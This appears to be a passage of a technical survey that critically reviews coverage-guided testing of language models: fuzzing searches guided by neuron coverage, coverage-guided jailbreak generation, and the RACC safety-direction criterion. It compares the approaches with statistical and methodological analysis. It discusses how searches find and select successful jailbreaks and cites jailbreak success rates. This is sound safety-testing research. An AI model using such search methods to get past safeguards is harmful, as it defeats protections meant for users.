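Ren and colleagues ran the largest of the three searches. They started with 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs and generated 10,000 altered ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. As in LeCov, inputs that make the model fail go on a list, and inputs that raise coverage without causing a failure go into the queue.

NC, NBC and SNAC take the least computation of the criteria, and three searches each used one of them. A fourth search kept an input if it increased coverage under any of the three.

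On the classification tasks, random alteration produced 1,589 errors, and every guided search produced more. To see which gains are larger than chance, treat each altered input as an independent trial. With $n = 10{,}000$ inputs per search and error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference between two rates is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For random alteration and NC, this is 0.52 percentage points, or about 52 errors. NC found only 15 more errors than random alteration, which is well within sampling error.

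| Guide | Errors in 10,000 | Extra errors | Extra errors in standard errors | The same if mutants of one seed share one fate | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 1,589 | – | – | – | – |
| NC | 1,604 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 97 s |
| NBC | 1,815 | 226 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 115 s |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 212 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 456 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 265 s |

About ten inputs descend from each seed, so the inputs aren't independent. Descendants of a seed close to the boundary between two labels are more likely to fail than those of a seed far from it. In the extreme case where all ten always pass or fail together, the experiment contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the standard error is about 3.2 times as large. The combined search would still be 2.6 standard errors ahead, which is unlikely to be chance, but chance could explain the results for NBC and SNAC.

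The true value is probably between the two columns. Some seeds may have far more than ten descendants in a guided search, which would add to the uncertainty. Starting all the searches from the same seeds would reduce it, because an unusually easy set of seeds would then help every search.

#### What the combined search adds

The gain from combining all three criteria is therefore probably real but hard to attribute to coverage. In this design, adding SNAC to NBC makes no difference to which inputs the search keeps, because an input raises SNAC by pushing a neuron above its training maximum for the first time, which always raises NBC too. NBC and SNAC therefore can't capture complementary aspects of the model's behavior here, although Ren and colleagues suggest that NC, NBC and SNAC all do.

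The combined search differs from the NBC search only in that it also keeps inputs that raise NC but not NBC. It found 230 more errors than NBC alone, although NC alone found only 15 more than random alteration. Keeping inputs that raise NC might help more when combined with NBC, but run-to-run variation is at least as likely an explanation. The difference of 230 is 4.1 standard errors if all inputs are independent, and 1.3 if inputs descended from the same seed either all cause errors or all don't. The counts again appear to come from a single run.

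The comparison also lacks a random queue like LeCov's. Ren and colleagues describe their baseline as random alteration of the initial dataset, which seems to mean that it alters each input at most once. The guided searches alter some inputs more than once, which usually moves them farther from the original. These inputs may cause more errors regardless of their coverage.

If the program makes five altered inputs from each parent and works through the queue in order, the first 5,000 inputs would come directly from the 1,000 seeds, as in the baseline, and would cause about 795 errors. To reach 2,045 errors, the other 5,000, whose parents had already been altered at least once, would have to cause 1,250. That's an error rate of 25%, compared with about 16% for inputs with one alteration. Selecting by coverage might have found parents more likely to lead to errors, or a second alteration might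 simply cause more errors whichever parents are selected. Comparing the results with those from a queue that keeps the same number of inputs at random would help distinguish these explanations.

The order of the results also fits the idea that searches find more errors because they keep more inputs. The NC search probably kept few inputs, because NC is often close to its maximum on these models, and it found hardly more errors than random alteration. NBC and SNAC rise easily with new inputs, even harmless ones, so those searches probably kept more. The combined search accepts every input that any single criterion would accept, and it found the most errors. But Ren and colleagues don't report how many inputs each search kept.

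They argue instead that repetition strengthens a weak signal. The search drops prompt changes that cause no new internal behavior and reuses those that do, so it gradually narrows toward regions where the model makes mistakes. This is plausible, but their own control found that harmless noise raises coverage about 95% as much as errors do. A search guided by coverage gains therefore mostly selects inputs for being new, whether or not they cause errors.

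#### Running time

Calculating all three criteria added about 265 seconds to the search. At its rate of 15.89%, random alteration would need about 2,870 more inputs to find another 456 errors. Ren and colleagues processed 32 inputs at a time, so this would take about 90 batches. Guidance therefore saves time only if each batch takes more than about three seconds. A small model such as BERT should be much faster than that. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods might take similar amounts of time. Calculating NC added 97 seconds and led to 15 more errors, which random alteration would find in about 94 more inputs.

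Using coverage to guide prompt generation makes more sense when checking an answer takes a lot of work. A program can check a predicted label instantly, but a person or another model has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. If judging takes most of the effort, a method that finds more failures per judged answer is worth some extra computation.

On the generation tasks, the added time was much longer, ranging from about 36 minutes for NC to 2 hours and 8 minutes for all three criteria. The measure for these tasks was the drop in BLEU, a score for how many word sequences an output shares with a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% with random alteration, 7.56% to 7.94% with one criterion, and 10.65% with all three.

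BLEU can fall even when the translation is correct. If an alteration changes the tense of a sentence, the correct translation changes too and matches the original reference less closely. The inputs with the most alterations would lose the most BLEU even if the model translated them perfectly. The 10.65% figure may therefore partly measure how much the search changed the inputs.

### More failures or new kinds of failure

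All three studies measured the number of failures or, with BLEU, the loss of quality, but not the number of kinds of failure. In ordinary fuzzing, a single bug can cause thousands of crashes, so testers group crashes by where in the program they occur before counting them. Language model failures need grouping just as much, but grouping them is harder because they don't occur at a particular line of code.

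Zhou and colleagues say their method promotes diversity among test cases, but they report no measure of it. If their success counts are running totals, all 32 working jailbreaks from the guided search could descend from one of the five original prompts, since each line of descent contains 50 prompts. The 12 from the random search could be spread over all five lines. In that case, the guided search would be better for producing many working prompts, but the random search would have exposed more weaknesses. If the figures are separate counts for each round, the 32 successes in round 5 must come from at least four lines, because each line has only ten prompts per round.

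The published LeCov algorithm gives slightly better information about how many distinct weaknesses the tests find. It ends each line of prompts at the first failure, so every finding comes from a different seed. But different seeds can still expose the same weakness. For example, fifty false answers to fifty history questions may all occur because the model guesses when it doesn't know a date.

The simplest measure for Ren and colleagues' results would be the number of seeds with at least one failing descendant. Their 1,589 errors from random alteration could come from as few as about 160 seeds or from nearly all 1,000. The extra 456 errors in the combined search might come from hundreds of seeds that random alteration never broke, or from seeds that it had already broken many times.

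Generating more working jailbreaks has little value in itself, because testers can get them from existing collections. JailBreakV prompts worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat 80.5% of the time, so 250 of them would produce about 200 successes, compared with 32 or 92 for the guided search. A generator is worth running if it finds failures that the collections miss, or if developers have trained the model to resist the known attacks.

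Coverage usually rises when a test suite includes more categories of prompts, but its link to errors is weak. A coverage-guided search might therefore find more kinds of failure even if it found no more failures in total, and the experiments so far would not have detected this benefit.

A test of whether coverage-guided search finds more varied prompts would need a measure of variety other than coverage, since the search selects for coverage and would score well on it automatically. For jailbreaks, a tester could count the distinct combinations of harm category and disguise type among the successful prompts. Two people could sort these prompts without knowing which search produced them. Plotting the number of distinct combinations against the number of answers judged would show whether a search keeps finding new ones.

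A developer could also test whether failures share a cause by training the model to resist half of the jailbreaks that a search found and then trying the other half. If these no longer work, the search probably found variations on a few weaknesses. If most still work, it probably found many separate weaknesses, although the training might instead have been too narrow to cover even close variations.

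*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) guides its search using the activity of a small set of safety-related neurons instead of general coverage.

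## Coverage of safety directions instead of all neurons

RACC (representation-aware coverage criteria) also measures only activity related to safety, but it uses directions in the model's internal state instead of individual neurons. It learns a few dozen of these directions from known harmful prompts and measures how widely a test suite spreads along them. Wei and colleagues posted the method as RACA in February 2026 and revised it in May. They argue that counting all neurons is the wrong measure for safety testing because any change in a prompt's meaning changes the activity of some neurons, whether or not it is related to harm.

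Wei and colleagues want a criterion to follow three principles:

- Paraphrases of prompts already in the suite should add little coverage.
- Harmless prompts, and attacks too weak to work, should also add little.
- Prompts that get the model to produce harmful content should add a lot.

### From hidden states to directions

A tester starts with a calibration set, by default 100 harmful prompts. The program runs each prompt through the model and records the running vector $h(x)$ after each of blocks 15 to 18. It subtracts the calibration set's average vector $\mu$, then uses PCA to find the 64 directions along which the calibration prompts vary most. The score of a test prompt $x$ on direction $v_j$ is its projection:

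$$f_j(x) = v_j^T\,(h(x)-\mu)$$

Wei and colleagues describe this score as a magnitude, so a large negative projection should count as much as a large positive one, but their formula keeps the sign.

Each direction combines thousands of neurons, and some directions correspond to a recognizable topic. On Vicuna-7B, the prompts that scored highest on one direction were requests for instructions on making weapons, and those that scored highest on another concerned self-harm.

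All the calibration prompts are harmful, so PCA finds how they differ from each other, not how they differ from harmless prompts. Subtracting the average removes anything they all share to the same degree.

### Six criteria

Three criteria treat each direction separately. Safety feature coverage (SFC) is the share of the $n$ directions on which at least one prompt in the test suite $S$ scores above a threshold $\epsilon$. Top-k feature coverage (TKFC) is the share of directions that rank among the $k$ strongest for at least one prompt. Feature intensity coverage (FIC) divides each direction's range into $K$ bins and counts the bins that the prompts reach.

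$$SFC = \frac{|\{j : \exists x \in S,\ |f_j(x)| > \epsilon\}|}{n}, \qquad TKFC = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in S} top_k(x)\right|}{n}$$

$$FIC = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |\{b : \exists x \in S,\ |f_j(x)| \in b\}|$$

These are NC, TKNC and KMNC with directions in place of neurons.

The other three concern combinations. Pairwise concept coverage (PCC) is the share of pairs of directions that one prompt activates together:

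$$PCC = \frac{|\{(i,j) : i<j,\ \exists x \in S,\ |f_i(x)| > \epsilon \text{ and } |f_j(x)| > \epsilon\}|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For the last two, the program sorts the calibration prompts into $M$ clusters by their scores. Let $f(x)$ be the list of a prompt's scores, $c_m$ the center of cluster $m$, and $m(x)$ the cluster nearest to $x$. Semantic cluster coverage (SCC) is the share of clusters that are nearest to at least one test prompt:

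$$SCC = \frac{|\{m : \exists x \in S,\ m(x) = m\}|}{M}$$

Cluster boundary coverage (CBC) looks for prompts that lie far from every center. Wei and colleagues describe it as the proportion of test prompts that do so. But such a proportion would usually fall when a tester adds everyday prompts, and the published scores never fall when a suite grows. They fit a different definition, the share of clusters with at least one distant prompt:

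$$CBC = \frac{|\{m : \exists x \in S,\ m(x) = m \text{ and } \|f(x)-c_m\| > \delta\}|}{M}$$

### An example with two directions

Suppose a model has three neurons, and four harmful calibration prompts produce the states (7, 2, 1), (1, 2, 1), (4, 4, 1) and (4, 0, 1). The average is (4, 2, 1). The states vary most in the first neuron and next most in the second, so PCA uses those as its two directions. It drops the third neuron, which never varies. The absolute values of the calibration scores form two clusters, centered at (3, 0) and (0, 2).

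The table adds four test prompts one at a time. It uses $\epsilon = 2$, $k = 1$, two bins per direction (0 to 2 and 2 to 4), $\delta = 2.5$ and, for NC, a threshold of 5.

| Prompt added | State | Scores | NC | SFC | TKFC | FIC | PCC | SCC | CBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (7.5, 2.5, 1) | 3.5, 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Its paraphrase | (7, 2.5, 1.5) | 3, 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
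| Everyday request | (4.5, 1.8, 9) | 0.5, −0.2 | 67% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Jailbreak | (6.5, 5, 1) | 2.5, 3 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The everyday request doubles NC because it activates the third neuron, which RACC does not count. The jailbreak leaves NC unchanged but raises five of the six RACC criteria, because it activates a second direction and combines it with the first.

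FIC and SCC also rise for the everyday request. A score near zero fills a low bin if no earlier prompt has filled it, and every prompt has a nearest cluster, however far away. This matters less in a large suite, where harmful prompts have already filled most low bins and covered most clusters.

### The controlled test suites

Wei and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Chat. The harmful prompts came from SorryBench, which has more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and the toxic part of OR-Bench. For each benchmark, they built a base suite of harmful requests and then added one of four kinds of prompt: additional harmful requests from the same benchmark, paraphrases written by Vicuna, everyday requests from Alpaca, or successful jailbreaks.

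The February version takes its jailbreaks from the benchmark's remaining prompts that the model did not refuse. These appear to be plain harmful requests rather than requests wrapped in templates, so length and format should affect the comparison with other harmful requests less than they would with templated jailbreaks.

The base suite produced exactly 200 TKNP patterns on Qwen and the enlarged suites produced 25% more, so the base suite probably has 200 prompts and each addition 50.

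These are the average increases in coverage across the three models in the February version.

| Criterion | More harmful requests | Paraphrases | Everyday requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFC | 5.18% | 0.58% | 0.00% | 5.01% |
| TKFC | 7.80% | 4.85% | 2.14% | 11.86% |
| FIC | 4.00% | 0.92% | 0.45% | 4.88% |
| SCC | 5.97% | 0.35% | 0.00% | 7.26% |
| PCC | 6.03% | 0.69% | 0.41% | 6.88% |
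| CBC | 5.95% | 3.02% | 1.56% | 10.13% |
| NC | 0.20% | 0.33% | 0.56% | 0.21% |
| TKNC | 7.29% | 7.83% | 27.97% | 9.48% |
| TKNP | 23.34% | 16.87% | 40.88% | 22.46% |
| TFC | 12.14% | 14.85% | 29.94% | 14.65% |
| NLC | 0.75% | −1.03% | 8.45% | 1.19% |
| **RACC average, SorryBench** | 5.82% | 1.74% | 0.76% | 7.67% |
| **Neuron average, SorryBench** | 8.75% | 7.77% | 21.56% | 9.60% |
| **RACC average, OR-Bench** | 11.02% | 6.74% | 2.68% | 17.89% |
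| **Neuron average, OR-Bench** | 7.90% | 21.65% | 43.26% | 12.89% |

On both benchmarks, all five neuron-level criteria rose most for everyday requests. This is misleading for safety testing, and Wei and colleagues call it catastrophically so. But a measure of novelty should rise for any input that differs from the base suite, as NC and TKNC did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

RACC satisfies the principle about harmless prompts. When everyday requests replaced part of the SorryBench base suite, the RACC average fell by 4.90%, while the neuron average rose by 16.76%. RACC also usually satisfies the principle about paraphrases. One exception is TKFC on OR-Bench, where paraphrases added 15.36%, slightly more than the 15.19% added by new harmful requests. Another is the larger model Vicuna-13B, where paraphrases raised the RACC average on SorryBench by 2.61% and new requests raised it by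 only 1.40%.

NC was already near its maximum on the base suites, and RACC's thresholds can also cause its scores to saturate. On Qwen, 200 OR-Bench requests brought both SFC and PCC to 1.00, so adding more tests could not raise either score.

### How well RACC recognizes successful jailbreaks

The evidence for the third principle is weaker. On OR-Bench, jailbreaks raised the RACC average 1.62 times as much as other harmful requests did, and the neuron-level average 1.63 times as much. On SorryBench, the ratios were 1.32 for RACC and 1.10 for the neuron-level criteria. RACC's main advantage is therefore that it ignores everyday requests.

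The size of the jailbreak effect also varies between experiments that should agree. Wei and colleagues report default-setting results for Vicuna-7B on SorryBench several times. The last row of this table averages the six criteria's default results in the May revision.

| Experiment | More harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison (February) | 7.62% | 7.63% | 0.0 points |
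| Test of calibration set size | 5.76% | 10.20% | +4.4 points |
| Test of the number of directions | 7.65% | 7.94% | +0.3 points |
| Test of each criterion's settings | 7.51% | 4.53% | −3.0 points |

If the experiments differ only in which 50 prompts they sampled, their results can still differ by several points, as much as the difference RACC is supposed to detect.

The May revision tests three settings for each of the six criteria on Vicuna, using both benchmarks. Jailbreaks raised coverage less than other harmful requests did in 29 of the 36 cases, equally in three and more in four. The revision nevertheless describes these results as showing that jailbreaks consistently and substantially raised coverage more.

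The tables may contain mistakes. At the default setting on SorryBench, adding jailbreaks left SFC unchanged, while replacing other prompts with them raised it by 3.64%. Both results cannot be correct if the two suites received the same jailbreaks, because the enlarged suite would contain every prompt in the other.

### Filtering a pool and picking out attacks

Wei and colleagues also tried two practical uses, one of which was test suite prioritization. They built a pool of 50% new harmful requests, 40% paraphrases and 10% everyday requests, and kept each prompt that raised the coverage of 200 existing harmful prompts by more than a threshold. On average, new harmful requests made up 70% of the prompts selected by the full RACC criteria on SorryBench and 67% on OR-Bench, compared with 39% and 50% for the neuron criteria. Random selection would give 50%.

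In the second task, attack prompt sampling, the pool contained successful and failed jailbreaks in equal numbers.

| Share of selected prompts that succeeded | RACC average | Neuron average |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench: Vicuna | 87% | 53% |
| SorryBench: Llama-2 | 63% | 48% |
| SorryBench: Qwen | 100% | 57% |
| OR-Bench: Vicuna | 68% | 45% |
| OR-Bench: Llama-2 | 67% | 48% |
| OR-Bench: Qwen | 77% | 47% |

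This is the best evidence that RACC can find failures, and it is consistent with other evidence that general neuron coverage can't. But the February version doesn't report how many prompts each method selected, so a perfect score for Qwen could come from five prompts or from hundreds.

Prompt topic could also explain part of the result. Wei and colleagues fill the calibration set with successful jailbreaks first, and draw it from the same benchmark as the test prompts. If a model answers harmful requests on some topics more readily than on others, the learned directions will mostly describe the topics it answers. RACC could then favor successful prompts because of their topic. A pool with equal numbers of successes and failures in each harm category would rule this out.

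### Calibration set and settings

Wei and colleagues recommend RACC partly because it needs little calibration data. They measured the RACC average for Vicuna on SorryBench with calibration sets of four sizes.

| Calibration prompts | More harmful requests | Paraphrases | Everyday requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.71% | 0.96% | 0.06% | 0.73% |
| 20 | 3.70% | 2.80% | 2.23% | 4.56% |
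| 50 | 6.04% | 3.39% | 1.13% | 8.31% |
| 100 | 5.76% | 2.79% | 0.22% | 10.20% |

The four kinds of prompt are ranked in the intended order when the calibration set has at least 20 prompts. A small calibration set also limits the number of directions, because PCA on 20 prompts can find at most 19. With 100 prompts the limit is 99, so a run that the revision lists as using 128 directions must have used more prompts or fewer directions. With 64 directions from 100 prompts, the weaker directions probably reflect a few individual prompts and would change with a different set.

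The default thresholds came from preliminary experiments. The May revision adds a variant, AdaRACC, that derives them from the calibration prompts. It sets $\epsilon$, for example, at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores. It allows adjustments only within the range of settings already tested. This should help with models such as Qwen, whose scores are so large that a fixed threshold saturates.

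### Harms outside the calibration set

RACC can measure a prompt only along the directions it has learned. In the three-neuron example, suppose a new kind of harmful request produces the state (4, 2, 9). This state differs from those of the calibration prompts only in the third neuron, so both of the request's scores are zero. RACC would treat the request as an ordinary harmless prompt, even if the model answered it. A test suite could reach full coverage without containing any request of this kind.

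Real harms are unlikely to separate so neatly, but evidence from probes suggests that the problem is serious. When Wang and colleagues trained harm classifiers on prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, the classifiers recognized between 0% and 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, depending on the model. RACC doesn't classify prompts, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they show that directions that work for one collection of harms can miss most of another.

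*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports that removing the weights behind one type of harmful output reduced other types. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while those for harm and for trivia questions hardly overlapped. An unfamiliar type of harm might therefore rely on the same weights as familiar ones. But that experiment concerns how models write harmful answers, and RACC analyzes only the prompt. RACC also subtracts the average harmful prompt, which removes much of what harms have in common.

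Once the general harm direction is removed, what remains of a harm category's direction could be mostly subject matter. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, compared closely matched prompts, such as plans for growing cannabis or tomatoes indoors. For each of 11 categories of harm, they averaged the difference in activations, removed the part along a general harm direction, and added the remainder to the activations of harmless requests. For hate and adult content, this made three models much more likely to judge a harmless request harmful. For five categories, including malware and fraud, it had little effect, so the remainder there was mostly subject matter.

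RACC's subtraction is less thorough, because a general harm direction can remain if its strength varies between prompts. RACC's 64 directions probably mix harm with topic.

### Whether RACC is a harm detector

A criterion that follows the second principle and ignores harmless prompts may do little more than detect harm, which wouldn't help a tester choose among harmful prompts.

RACC usually responds less to a paraphrase of a harmful request than to a new one, so it isn't purely a detector of harmful requests. Wei and colleagues argue that it responds to the diversity of risk categories. On SorryBench, new harmful requests added more than three times as much coverage as paraphrases, and replacing part of the suite with paraphrases lowered the RACC average by 7.00%. The learned directions also correspond roughly to kinds of risk, though they don't exactly match the benchmark's labels. Prompts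 from two of OR-Bench's categories, harmful and unethical, scored highest on the same direction because they all involved deception.

The calibration test gives some evidence that RACC can measure risks it wasn't calibrated on. The 20 calibration prompts represent at most 20 of SorryBench's 44 categories, yet new harmful requests raised coverage more than paraphrases did. But the difference was small (3.70% against 2.80%), and some of the new requests probably came from categories already in the calibration set.

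A direct test would calibrate RACC on 34 of the 44 categories, then compare how much coverage new prompts from those categories add with how much prompts from the ten omitted categories add. If the omitted categories added at least as much, the directions would be general enough to reveal gaps in a test suite. If they added as little as everyday requests do, a tester would have to know about a risk before RACC could measure it.

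Variety of risk is also hard to distinguish from variety of sensitive topics. On Vicuna, the OR-Bench prompt that raised PCC the most was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It activated 24 directions, or 276 pairs of them. The prompt asks for nothing harmful, but it counted as harmful because it came from the benchmark's toxic set.

Alpaca's harmless prompts are too easy a test to expose this problem. OR-Bench itself includes 1,319 requests that sound harmful but its moderation judged safe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that harm probes trained on another benchmark flagged 29% to 42% of them. If adding these requests to a suite raised RACC as much as adding toxic requests does, the criterion would measure coverage of sensitive subjects. Such a criterion could still help a tester assemble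 a broad suite, but it wouldn't satisfy the second principle.

### Choosing prompts, not writing them

For attack prompt sampling, RACC scores existing prompts and keeps some of them. It writes no new prompts, so it can't find a failure that no prompt in the pool triggers. These results therefore belong with test prioritization rather than test generation.

A coverage-guided search that used RACC instead of NC might waste less effort on changes unrelated to safety. But it would favor new combinations of the harms in the calibration set, and it would discard an altered prompt that was new only in ways outside the learned directions, unless that prompt had already made the model fail.
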